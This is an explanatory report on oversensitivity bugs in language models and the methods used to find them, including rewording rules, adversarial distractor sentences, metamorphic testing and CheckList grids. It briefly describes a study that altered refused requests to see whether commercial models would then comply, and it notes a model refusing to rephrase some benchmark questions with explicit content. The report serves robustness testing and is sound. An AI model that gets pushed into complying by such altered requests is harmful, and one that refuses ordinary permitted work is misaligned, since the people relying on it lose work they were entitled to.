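# Oversensitivity bugs in language models and the limits of testing before deployment

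## What an oversensitivity bug is, and how models are tested before release

An oversensitivity bug is a fault in a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text or picks an answer. A model with this bug changes its answer when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) give an example in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*. They gave a question-answering model a paragraph about several high-profile American cases that had led to closer scrutiny of misconduct by teachers. When they asked "What has been the result of this publicity?", the model correctly answered "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct". When they changed "What has" to "What's", it wrongly answered "teacher misconduct".

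The contraction is a perturbation, which is a small, deliberate change to an input. Typos and paraphrases are other examples. A perturbation causes a flip when the model answers the original input correctly and the perturbed one wrongly. Ribeiro and colleagues used a program that searches for rewording rules that cause many flips. They found that shortening "What is" or "What has" to "What's" flipped 2% of the answers the model had got right, and ending a question with two question marks instead of one flipped 3%. In one of the question-mark cases, the model's answer for the length of the Rhine changed from 1,230 km to "more than 1,050,000".

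Developers want to catch such faults before releasing a model. Most of the difficulties arise because a finite set of tests has to represent all the ways people will later phrase things.

### Two opposite faults

The term "oversensitivity" goes back to Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), which contrasts it with overstability. An overstable model gives the same answer even when the meaning of the input has changed.

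Jia and Liang explained the pair by comparing text with images. Computer vision researchers had already found that they could make a classifier change its label by adding noise too faint to see to a picture. An image is a grid of numbers, so a researcher can measure a change and keep it too small to notice. The picture still shows the same thing, so a classifier that changes its label is oversensitive. Text has no such scale, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence while adding another word may make no difference to the task. A tester can't distinguish these cases by counting the altered letters. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" differ only by a name and a digit, but they report different events.

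Jia and Liang thought reliable automatic paraphrasing was too hard at the time, because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, so they tested for overstability instead. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a stretch of the paragraph. They added a sentence to each paragraph that looked like an answer to the question but wasn't. A program replaced names, numbers and other key words in the question with similar or opposite ones, made up an answer of the right type, and combined them into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and threw out any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the model changed its answer from John Elway, which was correct, to Jeff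 Dean.

Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. People who took the same test also lost 13 points. The procedure tries up to five added sentences and keeps the worst result, so the human loss came mostly from ordinary slips. With just one added sentence, chosen at random, people lost 3.4 points, while the strongest of the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely lost 33.

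This is overstability, even though the model's answer changed, because the model failed to distinguish two sentences with different meanings. It treated a sentence about Jeff Dean and the Champ Bowl as if it were about the Super Bowl, and so gave the wrong answer.

Newer models have this fault too. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of that year 50 programming problems in which they had swapped key words, such as "max" for "min". They ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problem, so a program that still passed had solved the old task. Only 54% of the programs failed, and even this figure may overstate how often the models adapted to the change, because a program that was simply broken would also fail. When the researchers instead deleted much of the problem text but kept the function's descriptive name, the pass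 rate was still 85%. It fell to 65% when they also replaced that name with a neutral one, which suggests that the models were often reproducing a familiar solution and paying little attention to the problem text.

A model that gave the same answer to every input would have no oversensitivity bugs, so measuring only oversensitivity can be badly misleading.

In this report, "oversensitivity" always means that a model changes its answer when the question has not changed. Some others use the word for the refusal of harmless requests that contain an alarming word. *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, by Pu, Cheng and colleagues, uses it this way, as does Bocconi University, which gives the example of a question about buying "a can of coke".

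### Who decides that two inputs mean the same

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote the definition as a formula. For a model f, an input x and a reworded input x′,

SEA(x, x′) = 1 if SemEq(x, x′) = 1 and f(x) ≠ f(x′), and 0 otherwise.

SEA stands for "semantically equivalent adversary", and SemEq is 1 when the two inputs have the same meaning. A computer can check f(x) ≠ f(x′) instantly, but SemEq is harder to check. Nie (2019) points out in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models (ACL 2018)*, a write-up of a Stanford reading group's discussion, that linguistics has no precise and objective definition of meaning. In practice, people judge whether the meanings match. Ribeiro and colleagues had at least ten crowdworkers rate each pair from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (exactly the same meaning), and accepted the pair if the median was 4 or more.

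The judges check whether the edited sentence is equivalent to the original for the task at hand, which is a looser standard than synonymy. One rule in the 2018 study changes "is" to "was", so that "Ray Charles is legendary" becomes "Ray Charles was legendary". This edit doesn't change whether a film review is positive or negative, so a program that sorts reviews has a bug if its answer flips. The same edit would matter for a program that answers questions about who is still alive.

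A language model can now also judge whether an edit preserves the meaning of a prompt. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents a library of 68 ready-made perturbations and uses Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The model judged that the meaning was preserved in all of the formatting changes, such as extra spaces, but in only 74% of the word-level changes, such as typos and synonyms. If these judgements are right, about a quarter of the word-level edits that a tester would have considered harmless changed the meaning, and a different answer to one of those may be correct behaviour.

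### Why a good test score overstates performance in use

The standard measure of a model is held-out accuracy. Developers set aside part of their data, train the model on the rest, and measure the share of the set-aside questions it answers correctly. For n questions, this is (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)/n, where each v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Holding data back guards against a model that has memorised its training examples, but does little about gaps that the training and test data share. They share many because the same people collected both in the same way. Ribeiro and colleagues say this is why practitioners consistently overestimate how well their models will do. Their visual question-answering model, which answers questions about pictures, was trained on questions that begin with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Changing "What" to "Which", as in "Which color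 is the jet?", made 3.9% of its correct answers wrong. Held-out questions from the same source could hardly have revealed this. Changing "color" to "colour" made another 2.2% wrong, probably because the data came mostly from Americans.

Jia and Liang found the same effect when they tried to fix their models. They retrained one on paragraphs with added distracting sentences, and its F1 score on their test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they changed the test slightly, using different fake answers and putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end, the retrained model scored 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a few fake names, which was enough to raise its score on a test built like the training data.

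An average also hides flips that cancel out. Tran reports that swapping in easily confused words barely changed several models' overall accuracy on a multiple-choice test, even though it changed around fifty of each model's answers. About as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

A developer ultimately wants to know a model's accuracy on the deployment distribution, the mix of inputs it receives from real users after release. A test score is informative about that accuracy only to the extent that the test inputs resemble this mix, and often they were never meant to. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the inputs for evaluations before release are generally synthetic, handwritten, or real prompts chosen for being difficult or dangerous. Such inputs are useful for finding the worst a model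 can do, but they give little idea of how often something will go wrong in ordinary use.

Keeping the test questions secret does not solve this either. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that evaluates models on data they cannot have seen. Secrecy stops models from memorising the test, but a secret test in American spelling would still miss a bug triggered by "colour".

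### From fixed labels to free text

The models of 2017 and 2018 picked a label or a stretch of text, so a changed answer was easy to see. A chat model writes its answer freely, and two correct answers to the same question may not share a sentence. Its answers may also differ in substance even when the prompt stays the same. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) found large differences between repeated runs of identical prompts in leading models. Before calling a changed answer a bug, the tester therefore has to show that the two answers disagree in substance and that the rewording caused the disagreement.

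One way to isolate the rewording is to remove the randomness. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester writes k paraphrases of a prompt, collects one answer to each, and computes

PC@k = (number of paraphrases that get the most common answer) / k.

If four out of five paraphrases lead to the same answer, the score is 0.8. The score measures only whether the answers match, so a model that gives the same wrong answer five times scores 1. Chat products also usually run the model with randomness switched on.

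*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the randomness and compares whole distributions of answers:

S(x) = the average, over rewordings x′ of x, of D( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′) ),

where p(·|x) gives the probability of each possible answer to x, and D measures how far apart two such distributions are. To see why this helps, suppose a model answers "yes" in 60% of runs under one wording and in 55% under another. The wording has made very little difference, yet a tester who runs each version once will see two different answers 49% of the time. If the share of "yes" drops from 95% to 20%, there is something to repair. The averaging has a cost, since one disastrous phrasing among many harmless ones almost disappears in it.

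Findings differ somewhat on how much oversensitivity remains in chat models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that commercial models lose about as much accuracy under perturbations as models anyone can download. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reported stability scores of at least 0.96 for OpenAI's o4-mini under changes that keep the meaning, but only 0.47 for the much smaller phi4-mini when the input was of poor quality.

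### What happens before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company checks a new model. OpenAI runs the model on sets of questions in mathematics, coding, chat and other areas, and treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness. A fixed set of questions with a common scoring method is called a benchmark. A test suite is similar, but groups its test cases by the ability each one checks. Staff also spend a lot of time talking to the model, which they call "vibe checks". OpenAI runs safety evaluations too, which in 2025 dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The most capable models also undergo red teaming, or adversarial testing, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. Finally, a small number of users get the new model in an A/B test, which compares two versions by users' ratings and habits of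 use. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also describes assessments by outside parties.

Other developers' routines may differ, and common standards are new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, does not cover red teaming or the testing of AI agents, which need their own methods.

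No stage on OpenAI's list is specifically a search for oversensitivity bugs, and such a bug could pass through all of them. A benchmark typically has only one wording per question. Red teamers look for dangerous output, not factual errors such as a wrong length for the Rhine. In an A/B test, users word questions in their own way, but someone who asks a question once doesn't find out what another phrasing would have produced.

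At any of these stages, a tester has to produce inputs, judge the outputs, and estimate how much a failure would matter in use. Producing inputs now takes little time. Tran's library takes a median of 24 microseconds to make a perturbation that doesn't call a language model, although it can make only the kinds of change that someone thought to include. Judging outputs is simple for multiple-choice questions but laborious for free text, which the tester must either pay people to read or give to an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, and it may itself be sensitive to wording.

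Testers have the least to go on when they estimate how much a failure matters. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for estimates of severity and probability, but for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are very different from a misread contraction. Flip percentages don't show how much a failure matters either. Nie notes that the 2.2% for "colour" may only mean that 2.2% of the test questions contained the word "color" and the British spelling caused a failure in every one. The same 2.2% could also come from a word that occurs in 22% of questions and causes trouble in a tenth of them. Until testers know how often real users write "colour", they can't tell whether the bug affects almost nobody or every question about colour that a British user asks.

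## Automated search for rewording rules that change a model's answers

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues built a program that finds harmful rewordings, such as "colour" for "color", without anyone having to think of them first. It sends text to the model and reads the answers, with no access to the model's internals. It produces a short list of replacement rules that preserve meaning but change the model's answers on many inputs. They call each one a semantically equivalent adversarial rule, or SEAR.

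### Rewording a single sentence

The program starts from a question x that the model answers correctly and paraphrases it by translating it into another language and back. Two English sentences with the same French translation probably mean about the same thing. Ribeiro and colleagues trained translation systems between English and French and between English and Portuguese, and combined them to give each candidate paraphrase x′ a probability p(x′|x). This probability is low if x′ differs in meaning from x, and also if x′ is bad English, because a translation system learns what ordinary sentences look like.

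These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences. The probabilities of all the candidates for one sentence add up to 1, so a sentence with many good paraphrases has to share the total among them. Suppose one question has nine perfect paraphrases, and the system can also return the original wording. Each of the ten gets a probability of 0.1. If another question has only one perfect paraphrase, that paraphrase gets 0.5, although it is no better than the other nine. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divide by the probability that the system returns the sentence unchanged:

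S(x, x′) = min(1, p(x′|x) / p(x|x)).

S is now 1 for every perfect paraphrase of either question. The program treats x′ as equivalent to x if S is at least τ = 0.0008. To set this threshold, the researchers asked crowdworkers to judge a set of paraphrases and chose the value that best separated the equivalent ones from the rest. The threshold is lenient, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original wording and still pass.

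The program then gives the paraphrases to the model until the answer changes or the scores fall below τ. In one example, the model answered "pink" when asked "What color is the tray?" about a picture. It switched to "green" for "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?" and "What color is it?". It also answered "green" to "How color is tray?", but that isn't grammatical English, so we can learn little about the model from that change.

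### Turning a sentence pair into a rule

A developer reading thousands of altered questions would struggle to see what they have in common, so the program tries to turn each successful paraphrase into a general rule.

For the pair "What color is the tray?" and "Which color is the tray?", the shortest stretch of words that differs gives the rule "What" → "Which". This is too broad, because it would also turn "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". Adding the neighbouring word gives "What color" → "Which color", which is safe but only applies to questions about colour. So the program also replaces words with their parts of speech, which gives "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN". This version covers both "What kind of floor is it?" and "What resource was mined in the Newcastle area?".

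After doing this for every correctly answered question, the program has a large pool of candidate rules. It keeps a rule r only if

E[SemEq(x, r(x))] ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.1,

where r(x) is the sentence after the rule has rewritten it and E is the average over sentences. In other words, at least 90% of the rewritten sentences must count as equivalent to the originals. "What" → "Which" fails this test and "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN" passes.

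The 90% is only as reliable as the translation-based score, which decides at this stage what counts as equivalent. When experts later reviewed 20 of the surviving rules for each task, they accepted an average of 17.3 for sentiment analysis but only 8.7 for visual question answering. One rejected rule changed "Where are the water bottles?" to "Where is the water bottles?", and another replaced "on" with "in". Ribeiro and colleagues say a person still has to approve the rules because their score penalises changes of preposition too little and favours common words.

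### Choosing a short list

People will only look at a limited number of rules, B. The program looks for the set R of at most B rules that maximises

Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)),

where SEA is 1 for an oversensitivity bug and 0 otherwise. Each question x counts only once, through the best-scoring rule that flips it. A rule that flips only questions already covered by equally good rules adds nothing.

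Suppose rule A flips questions 1 to 4, rule B flips questions 1 to 3, and rule C flips questions 5 and 6, all with S = 1. With room for two rules, A and B together score 4, while A and C score 6. B flips more questions than C, but A already flips all three of B's questions.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly for every large pool. The program instead uses a greedy algorithm, which at each step takes the rule that adds most to the total. In the example it picks A and then C. Adding a rule never lowers the total, and a rule never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. These properties make the total a monotone submodular function, for which the greedy algorithm always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

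This guarantee covers only the choice of rules from the pool, so it doesn't mean that the program finds 63% of a model's oversensitivity bugs. If the translation systems never produce a certain rewording, no rule for it enters the pool, and the guarantee still holds even if that rewording would change many of the model's answers.

### The flip rates

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on a reading-comprehension model, a visual question-answering model and a simple sentiment classifier for film reviews. These are some of the rules the method found, with the share of previously correct answers each one flipped.

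| Task | Rule | Example after the change | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | ? → ?? | How long is the Rhine?? | 3% |
| | What is/has → What's | What's the NASUWT? | 2% |
| | What VERB → So what VERB | So what is a new trend in teaching? | 2% |
| | What did/was → And what did/was | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | 2% |
| | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | 1% |
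| Visual questions | What NOUN → Which NOUN | Which kind of floor is it? | 3.9% |
| | Who/What is/has → Who's/What's | Who's holding the baby? | 3.3% |
| | color → colour | What colour is the tray? | 2.2% |
| | Where/How is → Where's/How's | Where's the jet? | 2.1% |
| Sentiment | is → was | Ray Charles was legendary. | 4% |
| | movie → film | Yeah, the film pretty much sucked. | 2% |
| | film → movie | Excellent movie. | 1% |
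| | this → that | Now that is a movie I really dislike. | 1% |
| | The movie is → It is | It is terrible. | 1% |

The four visual rules together flip more than 10% of the predictions, which Ribeiro and colleagues consider a critical concern for anyone deciding whether to deploy the model. Rewordings involving contractions and "Which" questions changed the answers of both question-answering models, even though one answers questions about paragraphs and the other about pictures.

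Nie's warning that the 2.2% for "colour" may hide a much higher failure rate applies to the whole table, because every flip rate is the product of two numbers:

flip rate = (share of inputs that the rule applies to) × (share of those inputs that it breaks).

Almost every question ends in a question mark, so the rule that doubles it applies to nearly all of them, and it changes the model's answer to about one in 33. For the other rules, the published figures don't separate how often a rule applies from how often it changes the answer when it does, although the program has the information to count both.

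This also affects which bugs a developer sees. The greedy algorithm selects rules by total flips, so rules for common phrasings have an advantage. A rule that breaks every question containing some rare word would rank low or be left off the list, even though it would be the most serious bug for a user who needs that word.

### Do the rules expose real-world problems?

Ribeiro and colleagues say their method, unlike attacks that deliberately scramble or misspell words, lets developers detect real-world problems. This is plausible for most of the rules in the table, since people write "What's", "colour" and "??", and some of them would surely have run into these bugs.

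But all the changed answers come from held-out data. For sentiment analysis, the researchers went a little further by training the classifier on Rotten Tomatoes reviews and testing it on IMDb sentences, to imitate a developer who applies a publicly trained model to new data. They did not measure, for any of the three tasks, how often real users write the wordings that cause these changes.

The search also covers only a small part of the ways people reword things. The program's successful paraphrases differed from the originals by an average of 6.2 characters for visual questions and 9.0 for film reviews. When people tried to fool the same models, their edits averaged 18.1 and 43.3 characters. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that translation-based paraphrasing tends to keep the sentence structure and was too inaccurate for long texts, so they applied it only to single sentences. The program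 would never have split a question in two or put background before it, as users often do.

The method found real bugs in phrasings that people use, but it doesn't estimate how often users would encounter them. A short list of rules is also not evidence that few bugs exist.

Later work has tried to get closer to real phrasing. *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents AUGMENT, a system that bases its paraphrases on how users' language varies, including between demographic groups. It checks that each paraphrase follows the rewording instructions, keeps the meaning and looks realistic. On one benchmark for social bias and another for general knowledge, these controlled paraphrases revealed systematic weaknesses that unrestricted paraphrasing had obscured. The wording is more realistic, but the underlying questions still came from benchmarks, so the results don't show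 how often users ask such things.

### Language models as the source of rewordings

Testers no longer need to train translation systems to get paraphrases, because they can ask a language model. A language model can also restructure a whole question, which removes one of the main limits of the 2018 method. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote five new phrasings for each of almost 54,000 benchmark questions. It refused to rephrase only 31 questions, mostly because they contained explicit language or other content that triggered its safety mechanisms.

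A search can also adapt its rewrites to the model under test. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a system called MASTER has a language model rewrite a question repeatedly until the target model gets it wrong. The researchers then summarised the successful rewrites by hand as principles, such as changing the order of words or sentences. These principles serve a similar purpose to SEARs but are much vaguer. A program can apply "What NOUN" → "Which NOUN" to a million questions and count how many answers change, but someone applying "change the order" has to decide what to move and where. The researchers also note that paraphrasing can introduce ambiguity, in which case the target model's new answer may be a reasonable answer to a different question.

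Nie had criticised the 2018 search for generating paraphrases by trial and error until one worked. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, try to target the words that most influence the tested model's prediction. They hide one word at a time and measure how much the prediction changes, then have a language model remove or soften the word with the largest effect. On small models trained to sort film reviews, news and software issues, 4.63% of these edits changed the prediction and passed automatic checks of meaning and fluency. The figure was 3.91% when the language model edited a randomly chosen word instead, so targeting influential words helped only a little.

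### Testing without an answer key

The 2018 program needs an answer key to identify the questions the model got right. Answer keys are expensive, and a company often has none for its own task. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for one by checking whether two outputs are consistent with each other, not whether either is correct. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed it for ordinary software in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates the idea with squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of a large number can still check that the program gives the same result for the number and its negative.

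The rule that connects the two outputs is a metamorphic relation, written

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

A tester can check that whenever two inputs, x₁ and x₂, stand in a relation Rᵢ, the model's outputs stand in a relation Rₒ. To look for oversensitivity bugs, the tester can use an invariance test, in which Rᵢ is "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ is "the answers are the same". Other relations require the answer to change, for example when the tester replaces a word with its opposite, and these can reveal overstability.

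In one example from *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and asked which geological features glaciers form, telling it to use only that information. It answered "unknown", which was correct because the sentence doesn't say. After their program added random spaces to the input, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The program could flag the mismatch without having the correct answer to compare against.

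The study behind this tool is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), in which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni implemented 36 of the 191 relations they had collected from 44 earlier papers. They used ordinary code for simple edits such as typos, and a language model for harder ones such as paraphrases. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, which are now old models. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things.

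The models violated the relation in 18% of the tests. GPT-4 had the lowest violation rate at 14%, followed by Llama 3 at 18% and Hermes 2 at 21%. Paraphrasing caused violations in 17% of tests and keyboard typos in 21%. The highest rate, 80%, came from a relation that requires the answer to change. The tester swaps two entities in a one-directional relationship, such as parent and child, and the model should name the reverse relationship. Because the overall 18% mixes overstability with oversensitivity, it is not a modern equivalent of the SEAR flip rates.

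Cho and colleagues also compared the test results with the datasets' answer keys. In about 11% of tests, the original answer was correct but the relation failed. These cases are the closest in the study to flips, and checking only the original answers would have missed them all. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. But in 27%, the original answer was wrong and the test passed, so metamorphic testing caught only about a quarter of the wrong original answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes the same weakness in tests for invented facts.

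A smaller study, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026), tested seven more recent, openly available models on 19 science and mathematics problems. Each problem had eight versions, including the original and one that wasn't strictly equivalent. The score measures how closely a solution's text resembles a reference solution. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable model, keeping nearly the same score in 79.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for Hermes-4-70B. But Hermes-4-70B had the higher average score, 0.667 against 0.514, so a developer who chose the most stable model would have picked one whose solutions were further from the reference. Nineteen problems are also too few to support a firm ranking.

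With so many relations available, testers again have to choose a short list. In *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025) use genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter the most promising sets of relations. They look for sets that cause many failures while sending as little text as possible through the model, since developers pay by the amount of text. The search can also stack perturbations, such as deleting one letter and swapping two others in the same sentence, which the 2018 rules couldn't do. To avoid rewarding edits that turn a sentence into nonsense, Hyun and colleagues multiply the failure rate by the similarity between the old and new text. In their example, an edit with a 68% failure rate and a similarity of 0.11 scores 0.07, while a milder edit with a 33% failure rate and a similarity of 0.87 scores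 0.29. Replacing letters with lookalike characters and replacing words with synonyms that fit the context worked especially well on both Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Unlike the greedy algorithm, a genetic algorithm isn't generally guaranteed to get within a fixed fraction of the best result.

### How many of the failures are false alarms

Cho and colleagues checked 937 of the violations they had found by hand, and 62% were real faults. If that share held for all the violations, the true failure rate would be around 11% instead of 18%. This estimate is rough because they sampled equally from each combination of relation, task and model, regardless of how many violations it had produced. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and the task.

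The most common cause of false alarms was a bad edit. One misspelling rule changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to ask about the "apitpul" of Chile, so a different answer was reasonable. Other false alarms came from the program that compared the answers. It sometimes marked "unknown" and a longer way of saying the same thing as different answers, or treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both correctly described Charles II's relationship to Charles I.

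Repeating the tests doesn't reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. Among the hand-checked cases, 21% of the real faults failed every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad edits. These false alarms are more consistent because the edit has ruined the question for every run, while a real oversensitivity bug may show up only some of the time.

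Filtering out bad edits can greatly reduce the measured rate of changed answers. In one of Chen and Besenk's experiments, deleting the most influential word from film reviews changed a small model's classification 17.57% of the time. The figure fell to 1.71% after they removed edits that failed checks of meaning and fluency. The drop makes sense because the most influential word in a review is often the one that makes it positive or negative. Language models wrote much better edits than fixed rules did. People judged that 74.1% of the edits in which a language model removed or softened a word were fluent and kept the correct label, compared with 8.6% to 23.9% for the rule-based methods.

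The meaning check makes mistakes too. It rejected 108 of the edits that people reviewed, and the reviewers thought 66 of these had kept the correct label. It can also pass edits that it should reject. One of Chen and Besenk's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This edit scored 0.65, and anything above 0.08 passes, but a model that switches from positive to negative here may well be right.

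The highest false-alarm rate comes from tests of recent commercial models. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, altered requests that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had refused, to see whether the models would then comply. Among 1,836 altered prompts, automatic classifiers flagged 312 apparent failures, and people confirmed only 19 of them, or 6.1%. One likely reason is that real failures were rare. If 10 replies in 1,000 are real failures, and a classifier catches all of them but also flags a tenth of the rest, then 99 of the 109 replies it flags are false alarms. On a weaker model, which fails more often, a larger share of the same classifier's flags would be correct. So as models improve, testers have to read more false alarms for each real bug.

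Terragni suggests running the same metamorphic tests whenever the model or the prompt changes and checking whether the failure rate changes, which can be useful despite some false alarms. If about a third of the reported failures are false both before and after an update, a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15% still points to a real problem. The comparison is unreliable if the new version merely phrases its answers differently, because the program comparing them may then report more mismatches even though the answers are as consistent as before.

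## User studies of people looking for bugs with and without tools

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues ran two user studies to test whether their search program catches oversensitivity bugs that people miss. Both used the visual question-answering model and the film-review classifier, because a person can quickly judge whether their outputs are right. Later studies gave testers other kinds of help, such as a list of abilities to check or a language model that suggests tests.

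### Rewording one sentence at a time

In the first study, the researchers took 100 inputs per task that the model had answered correctly and showed each input to three crowdworkers. Each worker had ten attempts to reword the input so that the model changed its answer but the meaning stayed the same. Workers saw after each attempt whether the answer had changed, then submitted the successful attempt closest in meaning to the original. A paraphrasing program submitted its best-scoring paraphrase of each input. In a third condition, workers picked the paraphrase closest in meaning from the program's top five. Other crowdworkers then judged whether each submission kept the meaning. The slides for the conference talk by Ribeiro and colleagues give the success rates.

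| Source of the rewording | Visual questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, ten attempts | 33.6% | 25.3% |
| Program, best-scoring paraphrase | 36% | 26% |
| Program's top five, worker picks one | 45% | 33% |

The workers and the program were about equally good at finding bugs, and combining them worked better than using either alone. The program's top-ranked paraphrase sometimes changed the meaning, but its top five often included a good one that a person could easily spot.

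The workers and the program often succeeded on different inputs. In the 300 comparisons for visual questions, both succeeded in 18%, only the worker in 16% and only the program in 18%. For film reviews, the figures were 10%, 15% and 16%. The program, but not the workers, found that turning "Where are the men?" into "Where are the males?" changed the model's answer. The workers tended to make larger edits, and changed an answer by turning "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?". They could also use what they saw in the picture, such as by asking how many suitcases "are sitting on the shelf".

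This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many breakable inputs the workers and the program both missed. For visual questions, the program succeeded in 108 of the 300 comparisons, and the workers succeeded in half (54) of those. If workers also succeed on half of all breakable cases, their 101 successes imply about 202 such cases, or 67% of the total. The workers and the program together found 52%. The same calculation for film reviews gives 64%, against 41% found. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimates are probably too low, because inputs that the model only just gets right are easy for both the workers and the program to break, which increases the overlap.

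### Writing rules that apply to many sentences

The second study was about replacement rules, such as changing "What is" to "What's". Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Nie objects that, strictly speaking, the experts should have been linguistics students. Participants tried out rules in an interface that immediately showed how many correct answers each rule flipped and which sentences it changed. For each task, they had about 15 minutes to write up to ten rules that kept the meaning and flipped as many answers as possible. They then reviewed 20 of the program's rules and accepted those that kept the meaning, with only the first ten accepted rules counting.

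The experts' own rules flipped 3.0% of the correct answers to visual questions and 3.3% of those on film reviews. The rules the same experts kept from the program's output flipped 14.2% and 10.9%. Ribeiro and colleagues describe this as three to four times as many mistakes, although the ratio for visual questions is closer to five. Filtering also took less time than writing, at 10.1 minutes instead of 16.9 for visual questions and 5.4 instead of 12.9 for film reviews. The film-review rules were easier to judge because fewer of them contained parts of speech such as NOUN. The experts accepted most of the film-review rules but fewer than half of the visual-question rules.

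Adding the experts' rules to the program's raised the totals only to 15.7% and 12.5%. About half of the experts' flips were therefore on inputs that the program's rules already flipped. People had contributed more in the first study, probably because they could restructure whole sentences. A rewording such as "What is the blue van's location?" is hard to write as a search-and-replace rule, so the second study's task suited the program better. Only half the experts tried rules with parts of speech for visual questions, and 36% did for film reviews.

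### A grid of abilities to test

Replacement rules only reveal oversensitivity. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, presented CheckList, a method for building a test suite that covers other faults as well. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, typos, names, synonyms, the order of events, or who "he" and "she" refer to. The columns are three types of test:

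- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. A sentiment classifier should call "I didn't love the food" negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. If a tweet to an airline mentions Cuba and the tester changes this to Canada, the sentiment should stay the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its sentiment more positive.

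The last two types are forms of metamorphic testing, so the researchers could run them on ordinary tweets that nobody had labelled.

Testers can write many examples at once with a template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}". Three negations, four verbs and five things give 60 sentences. A small language model suggests words for the blanks, and the tester keeps the suitable ones.

In November 2019, the researchers tested the sentiment classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. These are some of the failure rates.

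| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random web address or user name | Invariance | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Change a place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Change a person's name | Invariance | 2.4% | 15.1% | 9.1% |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
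| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
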